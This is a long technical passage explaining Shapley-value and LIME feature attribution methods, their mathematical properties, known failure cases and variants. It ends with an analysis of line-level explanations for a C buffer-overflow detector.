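Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to Kumar and colleagues, Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the model, and the marginal version never does this. Adler and colleagues take the opposite view, since a model can discriminate through a proxy. For example, a lender's model might not take an applicant's ethnicity as an input but still rely on a neighbourhood that reveals it. The marginal version gives ethnicity zero credit, while the conditional version can show the connection. In the two-feature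 example, the marginal version better answers the narrower question of what the model used, because the model did not use the second feature.

The conditional version is also hard to compute because it requires the distribution of the hidden features given every possible set of visible ones. For text, a language model could supply words that fit, but the explanation would then depend on that second model too.

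Shapley values also depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent features, A and B, are both 1, and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), A and B each get 0.375. Now add a feature C that always copies B. Under Kumar and colleagues' formulas, A's value rises to 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. A now looks more important than B and its copy combined, although the model's output is the same for every input that can occur. Kumar and colleagues warn that if B were a sensitive attribute and C a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures.

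Frye and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If C is known to be an effect of B, C gets a value of zero and the other values return to what they were. But the analyst has to know the causal order, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

Copied features can also make attributions change when someone retrains the model. One training run may produce a model that uses the first copy, and the next an equally accurate model that uses the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The core proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many models and no longer ranking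 correlated features against one another. This is sensible for someone studying the data or the training procedure, but someone explaining one finished model can't use the average in the same way, because it may credit both copies when that model uses only one.

### Scores for texts that nobody would write

The marginal version got its values of 0.5 and 0 by running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), two inputs that never occur. The model's outputs there happened to be sensible, but training does not constrain them. Suppose the model had output 10 for (1, 0) and was otherwise unchanged. Its outputs on real inputs would be the same, but the marginal values for (1, 1) would be 2.75 and −2.25. The conditional values would remain at 0.25 each, since they depend only on inputs that occur. For the same reason, they would be 0.25 each for a model that reads only the second feature, so they can't show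 which copy a model reads.

Kumar and colleagues give a more realistic example, a dataset in which one column is the product of two others. Marginal masking replaces the product with a number that doesn't match the two factors, so the model has to extrapolate to a kind of input that wasn't in its training data.

Masked texts are off-distribution in the same way. The Shapley formula gives equal weight to each possible number of visible words, so in a 200-word review, half the weight in each word's average falls on comparisons with at least half the words masked. If a classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data contained nothing like these texts. Some language models learn a mask token during pretraining, but usually with only a small share of the words masked.

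The score can therefore change after masking because the word is missing or because the remaining text is strange. For example, if short reviews in the training data were mostly complaints, the classifier might score any nearly empty text as negative. If masking deletes words, ordinary words would then get positive attributions partly because each makes the review longer. The values would be calculated correctly and still add up, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier treats those words as praise.

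A model's strange response to a masked text is still part of its behaviour, and a researcher who wants to map that behaviour on all inputs may want to know about it. It matters less to a user who asks why one ordinary review got its label. Developers can also train the classifier on masked texts, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes a condition of faithfulness. But this produces a new classifier, and an explanation of it may not apply to the old one.

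Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also deliberately build a classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide a feature it relies on.

### Shares of a total as a measure of importance

Kumar and colleagues also object to Shapley values even when the features are independent and the marginal and conditional versions agree. Their argument starts from the older form of the uniqueness theorem, which assumes symmetry, a zero share for players who contribute nothing, and additivity. Additivity means that when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games. Without additivity, other ways of dividing the total become possible.

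They then argue that additivity suits only some models. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which matches what most people mean by importance. Shapley values are less helpful for a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, the expected product is zero whenever any of them is hidden. All the credit therefore goes to whichever feature is revealed last, and averaging over every order gives each feature an equal share.

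If a model outputs x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. But raising x₂ by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising x₁ by 1 would add only 0.1. The equal attributions therefore don't help someone decide which feature to change.

Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem uses consistency instead of additivity but arrives at the same values, so the objection still applies. A better reply is that equal shares are reasonable here, because neither factor produces anything without the other and the Shapley rule was designed to divide a joint result. The example counts against Shapley values only if importance means sensitivity to change. Kumar and colleagues care about change because people often want an explanation in order to act on it. They describe a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed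 with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so the attribution is +2. The large positive value might encourage the person to raise x further, but any change to x would lower the score.

Kumar and colleagues allow that Shapley values can be useful in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Merrick and Taly, whose proposal they discuss, try to provide one by letting the user choose a comparison group, so that the values explain why an applicant's score differs from that group's. This makes the question clearer, but each value is still an average over many versions of the applicant with some features replaced, so it doesn't give the effect of any single change. The complaint about masking rules has become a standard caveat. A July 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*,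 cites Kumar and colleagues for the point that the choice of value function substantially affects the attributions.

### Irrelevant features with large values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to exact Shapley values, so better sampling cannot answer their objection. They define relevance through sets of features that guarantee a prediction, meaning that the model gives the same output whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. Such a set is minimal if dropping any one of its features would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

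Their second premise is that a measure of importance should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. They then show by calculation that Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant features and zero for relevant ones.

One of their examples has three features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the model outputs the second, and otherwise it outputs the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two features together guarantee this output, and neither does alone, so the third is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature is relevant because it and the second together guarantee the output, but its Shapley value is 0.

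The third feature gets credit because the Shapley formula includes cases in which the first feature is hidden. The model may then output the third feature, so revealing that it is 1 raises the average output. But in the actual input, the first feature is 1 and the third has no effect.

The ranking can even be reversed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a model with two features and these outputs:

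| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1. With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 0.75. The average becomes 1 if only the first feature is visible and 1.25 if only the second is. The first feature contributes +0.25 when it is revealed first and −0.25 when it is revealed second, which averages to 0. The second feature, which is irrelevant, contributes +0.5 and 0, which averages to 0.25. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes-or-no models with any number of features.

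Defenders of Shapley values can say that relevance and Shapley importance are different measures. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, on the grounds that earlier papers justified Shapley values by promising a zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction". The disagreement seems to be about what "influence" means. In the Shapley axiom, a feature has no influence only if revealing it never changes the average output, whichever other features are visible. The third feature in the three-feature model doesn't meet that condition, so the values don't break the axiom. But a user who takes a large value to mean that the feature helped determine this particular output will be misled.

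*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from counting every subset of features, including some that should not count. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function instead. In their strict version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee that the output stays the same, and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-feature model, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0.

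For some classes of logical circuits, programs can compute ordinary Shapley values quickly, but computing this strict version is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The strict values also divide up the guarantee rather than the model's score. For a text classifier, a guarantee would have to hold for every possible replacement of the other words, and few short phrases could provide that.

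Létoffé and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, which applies the ordinary SHAP software to the yes-or-no question of whether the output stays the same. They tested it on six small decision trees already known to cause problems. The usual SHAP scores ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while the modified scores did so for none. This result is not guaranteed in general, because exact Shapley values can also mislead for yes-or-no models.

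Approximating Shapley values adds further errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's feature rankings with those from exact Shapley values, using small decision-tree models for six public datasets. The software put every pair of features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

### Predicting how the model responds to change

People often read attributions as predictions about what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. The paper proves that, for a large class of models and attribution methods, such inferences can be no better than guesses.

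The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is local accuracy with the average score over a set of reference inputs as the starting value. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP isn't linear, since it gives 0.25 to the ignored copy in the two-feature example. But when the features are independent, both versions give the same attributions, so conditional SHAP has the same problem.

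Two assumptions complete the argument. Some reference inputs must lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about, and the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant with an income of 50,000 a score of 0.6, and the score rises with income between 45,000 and 55,000. If the average score over the reference applicants is 0.4, completeness requires an attribution of +0.2. If the model is then changed only for incomes above 100,000, so that the average becomes 0.8, the attribution becomes −0.2, although nothing has changed for this applicant or anyone with a similar income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in models with many features,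 too, any behaviour near the input can occur together with any attribution.

So no rule for reading the attribution can reliably distinguish a rising score from a falling one. If a rule is right in 80 per cent of cases of one kind, its guaranteed success rate on the other kind is at most 20 per cent, which a weighted coin would also achieve. These are worst-case figures over all the allowed models, and real training may never produce the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then checked if the attributions could be used to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

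SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a reference input to the actual one, did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because they use only small changes to the input. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. That result is for single pixels, however, and people looking at a highlighted image usually care about whole regions.

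The theorem doesn't apply directly to highlighted words either. Bilodeau and colleagues state it for continuous features and say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word in a SHAP calculation has only two values, visible or masked. The same kind of mistake still occurs with words. In "not good", SHAP gives "good" a small positive value, although deleting the word raises the score.

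Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. In their example, a user wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect, with no false alarms, more than 90 per cent of models whose output moves by over 1 per cent when the pixels change by 5 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing a single word can take as little as one extra run without the word, but the user has to choose how to remove it, and the result holds only for that choice.

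## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

Unlike SHAP, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost linearly for inputs close to a given input, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight. LIME fits its linear surrogate in that neighbourhood, so the faithfulness of its attributions depends on which inputs count as close and how well a linear formula fits there.

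### From one input to a few coefficients

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Choose the units. In a text they are the distinct words, so a review that contains "good" ten times has one unit for "good".
2. Draw a random subset of the units to keep.
3. Mask all the others.
4. Run the model on the masked copy and record the score. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
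5. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
6. Select K units, for example ten, with Lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
7. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from the presence or absence of those K units.
8. Display the K coefficients as coloured words, highlighted patches or bars.

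In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the surrogate g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the masked copies. Each copy z has a list z′ of ones and zeros that shows which units are visible, and the squared term measures how far the surrogate's output is from the model's score. G is the family of allowed surrogates, here the linear ones. Ω(g) penalises complexity and is zero if the surrogate uses at most K units and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use Lasso as an approximation. The last line is the exponential kernel, which sets the weights using a distance D and a kernel width σ. With a small σ, only copies with very few units masked get much weight.

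The software doesn't follow the paper in every step. The documentation for the Python LIME package lists "auto" as the default method for selecting units. In the R version, according to R-universe's manual *Package 'lime'*, "auto" adds units one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits one regression to all units and keeps those with the largest coefficients. Lasso is only an option. Two papers that both report "LIME" results may therefore have selected their units differently.

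### Words and superpixels

For text, the default software first draws how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws which ones. It deletes every occurrence of each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out this scheme, which produces copies ranging from nearly complete to empty. (For program code, the units are usually lines.)

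For images, the units are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe the default settings in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. The quickshift algorithm groups pixels into superpixels by colour and position. LIME then makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, every superpixel has a one-in-two chance of staying visible, and LIME fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour.

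These coin tosses make image explanations less local than the name suggests. Garreau and Mardaoui found about 60 superpixels per photograph on average. With 60 tosses, nearly all copies have between 22 and 38 superpixels visible. Fewer than one run in ten would contain even a single copy with at least 45 visible, apart from the original image, which the software adds to the sample. The kernel can't give weight to nearby copies that the sampling hardly ever produces. An image explanation from LIME therefore mostly describes how the model reacts to photographs with about half their area hidden, which are off-distribution inputs for most classifiers. (*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes a variant that has a generative model fill the gaps with realistic content.)

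The fill colour matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden superpixels, whereas the default average colour may change a patch very little. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that a superpixel can then get a coefficient near zero although it is important. Their formula for linear image models shows this exactly:

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u of superpixel j

Here βⱼ is the superpixel's coefficient, λᵤ is the model's weight for a pixel, ξᵤ is the pixel's value and ξ̄ᵤ is the value that replaces it. If the model gives every pixel in the superpixel the same weight, the differences from the average cancel and the coefficient is zero, however large the weight is.

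Quickshift can also draw poor boundaries. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME's automatic division fails when an image is noisy or when one object partly covers another. If a superpixel contains part of a car and part of the road, it gets only one coefficient, so the display can't show which of them mattered.

### What the kernel changes

An example with four units shows how the weights work. LIME usually uses the cosine distance for D, so a copy's distance from the full input is one minus the square root of the share of units still visible. The software weights each copy by the kernel exp(−D²/2ν²), with a width ν of 0.25. The last column below shows the weights Kernel SHAP uses instead.

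| Units visible | Cosine distance | LIME's weight per copy | Shapley kernel's weight per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0003 | Infinite |

LIME gives a copy of the input less weight the more of its units are hidden. The Shapley kernel, by contrast, gives a copy with one visible unit at least as much weight as a copy with three.

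Suppose an image has four patches, and a classifier gives a score of 1 if patches A, B and C are all visible and 0 otherwise. Patch D has no effect. Fitting a linear surrogate to all sixteen subsets, each used once, gives these coefficients:

| Weighting | A, B and C, each | D | Sum | Surrogate's score for the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow kernel | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME's default kernel | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
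| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Shapley kernel | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four weightings rank A, B and C above D, but the coefficients differ in size by a factor of four. With a very narrow kernel, only the full image and copies with one patch missing count, so the result is the leave-one-out attribution. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, the difference of averages that TokenSHAP estimates. LIME's default lies between the two. Its coefficients add up to 1.38, but the scores of the full and empty images differ by 1, so a LIME coefficient isn't a share of the score.

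Garreau and Mardaoui derived a general rule for such detectors. If the shape the model detects extends over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each superpixel gets an importance of about 1/2^(p−1). They describe this as an even division of the importance, but the total shrinks as p grows. With five superpixels, each gets about 0.06, for a total of about 0.31. An object that quickshift cuts into many pieces may therefore look less important than an equally decisive object in one piece.

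Changing the kernel width can flip the sign of a word's coefficient. In the earlier example of "not good", a narrow kernel gives "good" its leave-one-out value of −0.25, while equal weights give it +0.075. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same effect in a real text, where the coefficient of "came" was negative for a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

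### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Their answer is the Shapley kernel:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|)]

M is the number of units, |z′| is the number of visible ones, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of subsets of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty and the full input, so their weights are infinite. A program can't use infinite weights, so it imposes the constraints they imply by fixing the surrogate's starting value at the score of the reference input and requiring the coefficients to add up to the rest of the full input's score. The regression must also omit the penalty Ω. Under these conditions, it returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every subset, and Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of subsets.

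Lundberg and Lee found that estimating all the Shapley values together in one regression takes fewer model runs than sampling each unit's marginal contributions separately. LIME's kernel and penalty are rules of thumb that don't produce Shapley values, and in the example with four patches, the resulting explanation lacks local accuracy.

Kernel SHAP's surrogate, however, isn't a local approximation in LIME's sense, because Kernel SHAP gives a nearly empty image as much weight as a nearly complete one. Someone who wants to know how the model reacts to small changes to this photograph has a reason to prefer LIME's weights, provided the sampling produces copies with small changes.

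### Why two runs disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so coefficients vary between runs. Suppose the surrogate typically misses the model's score by 0.2. With 1,000 copies of an image, the standard error of a coefficient is then about 0.013, and two superpixels whose coefficients differ by 0.02 can easily swap ranks between runs. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Fixing the random number generator's seed makes every run identical, which hides the error but doesn't reduce it.

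Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number of copies required by their theorem is too large to be a practical guide, because it includes the factor e^(10/ν²), about 10^69 at the default width. In practice the coefficients settle much sooner. For a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients from 100 runs with the default 5,000 copies clustered around the predicted values. Adding copies reduces the randomness, but the values that the coefficients settle on still depend on the kernel and the masking method.

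Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, separated the effects of random sampling and of the settings on LIME's explanations. They generated artificial tables with eight features and divided them into six regions, each with its own rule based on three features. They then trained a random forest, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the top three features. The selections varied between runs. In three of the regions, LIME also ranked the features that separate the regions above those that matter inside them. For tables, LIME draws new values from a range about as wide as the training data, so many of its samples fell in other regions and its explanations described the model over a wider area than the user probably had in mind. When Zhang and colleagues cut the spread to a tenth for a point in one of these regions, LIME found the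 three local features.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove that a simplified version of LIME for continuous features gives similar explanations for similar inputs if it uses enough samples. This guarantee weakens as the changes to the input get smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also used LIME to explain a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into electronics and cryptography with 92 per cent accuracy. For one message, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another, it selected words with no clear connection to either topic, which they treat as uncertainty about whether the model is credible. LIME may not be at fault here, since the classifier may have relied on those words.

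### Checking the surrogate

LIME's surrogate makes its own predictions, which allows a check that a list of attributions alone doesn't. The simplest check is to compare the surrogate's score for the original input with the model's. In the four-patch example, the surrogate gives 0.71 and the model gives 1. The Python package can print the surrogate's prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on all the masked copies and showing the result to the user. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces. In the four-patch example with equally weighted copies, R² is only 0.43, because a sum can't reproduce a rule that depends on three patches being present at once. The ranking of the patches is still correct, so a poor fit is mainly a warning about the sizes of the coefficients and the combinations that the display leaves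 out.

A surrogate can also mislead when it fits the model closely. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Hiding any patch leaves the rest of the picture sepia, so the score may hardly change. A surrogate with every coefficient at zero would then have almost no error, but it would miss the colour tone on which the model relies. The fit measures how well the surrogate matches the model on the masked copies, not whether the units were the right ones to mask.

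### What theory says about simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau tested LIME on models whose workings are known. One decision tree outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words large coefficients and all others coefficients near zero, with more weight for words near the top of the tree. LIME's explanations are also linear in the model, so its explanation of an average of trees is the average of its explanations of each tree, and the result extends to models such as random forests.

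For a linear text classifier that uses TF-IDF values, LIME gives each word a coefficient of about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The extra 36 per cent appears because the classifier scales every document's values to the same overall length, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words rise. LIME still ranks the words correctly, but its coefficients add up to about a third more than the classifier's score.

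These papers give no comparable result for deep networks. Garreau and Mardaoui instead compare LIME with Integrated Gradients. They argue that if a model is smooth enough, LIME's coefficients should resemble the Integrated Gradients values added up over each superpixel. On 1,000 images per model, they compared the two methods' top five superpixels using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in both lists. Random lists would score about 0.05 on the larger photographs.

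| Model | Images | Jaccard index for the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | Small (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 |
| Network with 12 layers | Small (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, 88 layers | Large photographs | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3, 159 layers | Large photographs | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five superpixels, far more than chance would produce. But the approximation clearly gets worse for the larger networks, which people most need to explain. The two methods also use the same superpixels and fill colours, so both could give the same wrong answer.

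### Repairs and their costs

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, review nearly fifty variants of LIME and sort LIME's problems into five kinds: explanations that aren't specific enough to the input, surrogates that fit badly, displays that are hard to interpret, instability, and slow computation. Most fixes change one or two steps of the procedure, and each has a drawback or adds an assumption.

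| Variant | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | A segmentation model draws the patches | The explanation depends on a second model |
| DLIME | Neighbours from clusters of the training data replace random samples | The user needs the training data |
| S-LIME | The program estimates how many samples a stable result needs | Often more model runs |
| OptiLIME | The program searches for a width that balances stability and fit | A compromise on both |
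| BayLIME | The regression can include prior beliefs about the coefficients | The result depends on those beliefs |
| QLIME | A quadratic surrogate replaces the linear one | One number per unit no longer describes it fully |

*LIMEcraft* lets a person outline the object before the software divides the rest of the image into patches. The patches then match something meaningful, but the person may draw only the boundaries they expect to matter.

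Knab and colleagues stress that the problems are connected. A more local explanation can take longer to compute, while using more computation can make the result more stable. They couldn't say which variant is best because only about half have public code and many papers compare their version only with the original LIME. Papers also use inconsistent measures, which makes it harder to tell where a variant does worse.

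### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers whose word use can be inspected directly. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of the words used, for both models and both datasets. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

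The result shows that LIME can find a short list of decisive words, but it is weaker evidence about large networks, which can combine hundreds of tokens and have no such list to check against. Logistic regression is also close to the linear surrogate that LIME fits, and recall doesn't penalise extra words.

A second experiment used some more opaque models, including a random forest with averaged word embeddings. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked which predictions changed when they removed those features. LIME's surrogates predicted these changes better than the three alternatives for all four classifiers. This is evidence that the surrogates could predict the effect of deletions, but the models were much smaller than current ones.

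The newsgroup example is more persuasive, because tests on other data confirmed what LIME showed. A classifier distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On new web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of these accidental cues reached 69.0 per cent, although it had done worse on the original test.

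The best-known experiment used the wolf classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, all correct except those for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

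| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights helped people see the fault, but the study had no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. The study also didn't test whether another highlighting method would have worked as well. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network, so the study didn't test LIME on the decisions of a whole deep network. Twelve students had suspected snow from the start, and the cue was easy to recognise once highlighted, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIME would expose a cue that nobody suspects, or one like sepia toning that no single patch contains.

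## How LIME marks lines of code, and what the marked lines show

Developers review and repair code line by line, so when a detector flags a function, they want to know which lines led to the warning. Two designs are called line-level LIME. One masks whole lines and fits a coefficient for each. The other does this for tokens, then marks each line based on the tokens it contains.

A short function in C shows the difference:

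```
1  void greet(char *name) {
2      char buf[16];
3      strcpy(buf, name);
4      puts(buf);
5  }
```

Line 2 reserves a 16-byte buffer, line 3 copies a name into it without checking the name's length, and line 4 prints the result. A name that doesn't fit overwrites the memory next to the buffer.

### From token scores to line marks

With lines as units, the coefficient of line 3 estimates how much the detector's score changes when that line disappears. With tokens as units, no coefficient belongs to a line, and the programmer has to choose a rule for combining the token scores. Suppose LIME gives `buf` a score of +0.30, `strcpy` +0.20, `name` +0.05, `char` and `puts` −0.10 each, and everything else zero. Two simple rules produce these marks:

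| Line | Sum of the token scores | Number of tokens with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules rank the faulty copy first, but they rank line 1 differently. Counting gives `name` the same weight as `buf`, although `name` has only a sixth of the score, so line 1 ties with the buffer declaration. If every line with a positive token counts as suspicious, four of the five lines are marked.

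LIME masks every occurrence of a token at once, so the score of `buf` is the effect of removing it from lines 2, 3 and 4 together, and can't show which of those lines it mattered in. Line 4 only prints the text, but `buf` adds as much to its score as to the score of the line with the faulty copy.

### Deleting, blanking and replacing a line

Masking whole lines avoids this problem but creates another, because code has strict rules about what can be missing. In this function, only line 4 can be deleted without causing an error or a new bug. Deleting line 1 or line 5 leaves an unmatched brace, and deleting line 2 leaves `buf` undefined in two places. Without line 3 the function still compiles, but line 4 then prints whatever was in memory, which is a different bug that a good detector might flag.

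Blanking a line replaces it with an empty line. Later lines keep their original numbers, but blanking causes the same errors as deletion because a C compiler ignores blank lines. If the detector's preprocessing also discards white space, blanking and deletion give the detector the same input.

Replacement puts something else in the line's place. A lone semicolon is a valid statement, so it works for lines 3 and 4, but it doesn't declare `buf` or close a brace. A comment such as "line removed" adds words that the detector may react to. A line from another function looks more like real code, but it often uses variables that this function doesn't have.

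*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) removes statements using the program's syntax tree, the diagram of nested parts that a compiler builds before translating the code. It deletes the statement's branch and turns the rest back into text, so the braces always match, but a variable can still lose its declaration. The paper points out that most models of code accept programs that don't compile, so they still return a score. Removing statements is riskier for models that need a graph of the program, because a parser must be able to read the damaged text. For these models, an explanation tool can leave the text unchanged and blank out the numbers that represent a statement in the graph.

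Even when the detector returns a score, damaged code is usually unlike the code it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested whether this affected their explanations by retraining the models with additional programs that resembled the cut-down ones. Their method almost always picked the same statements for the retrained models as for the originals. This suggests that the unusual inputs had not produced those explanations, but it isn't proof, because a retrained model is a different model.

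### Both lines needed, or either one enough

LIME would still have a more basic limit even if every masked copy made sense. Suppose the units are the five lines of the function, and the detector's score is 0.9 if lines 2 and 3 are both present and 0.1 otherwise. This would be reasonable, since the unchecked copy operation is dangerous only if there is a small buffer to overflow.

If LIME fits its surrogate to all 32 subsets of the lines with equal weights, each line's coefficient is the average score of the copies that contain the line minus the average score of the copies that don't. Half of the copies that contain line 2 also contain line 3, so the copies with line 2 average 0.5. Copies without line 2 all score 0.1, so line 2 gets a coefficient of 0.4. Line 3 also gets 0.4 by the same calculation, and the other lines get zero. The surrogate predicts −0.1 when both lines are masked and 0.7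 for the full function, which the detector scores at 0.9.

A cruder detector might give a score of 0.9 if either line is present. Copies with line 2 then average 0.9, and copies without it average 0.5 because half of them still contain line 3, so the difference is again 0.4.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficient of each line, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each line | 0.4 | 0.4 |
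| Share of variation the surrogate reproduces (R²) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Surrogate's score for the full function | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| LIME coefficient of each line, default kernel | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Fall in the score when one of the two lines is missing | 0.8 | 0 |

SHAP doesn't distinguish these cases, because it gives each line 0.4 whether both lines are needed or either one is enough. If both are needed, the whole 0.8 goes to whichever line is added second, and if either is enough, it goes to whichever is added first. Each line is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its average is 0.4.

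The two highlights look the same, but changing one line is enough to remove the first detector's warning, while the developer would have to change both lines to remove the second's. The second detector is also worse, because it flags every function that declares such a buffer, even if nothing is ever copied into it. Someone who saw the two highlighted lines would probably still think it recognizes the overflow.

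Some signs of the difference appear outside the highlights. The surrogate's score for the full function is too low in the first case and 1.1 in the second, which is impossible for a probability. With LIME's default kernel and each subset used once, the coefficients also differ, at 0.52 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. But the display still shows two equally dark lines, and nobody can tell from one picture whether 0.28 is high or low for this detector. Testing the lines directly takes less computation. Deleting each line separately requires two model runs, and the score either collapses or stays the same.

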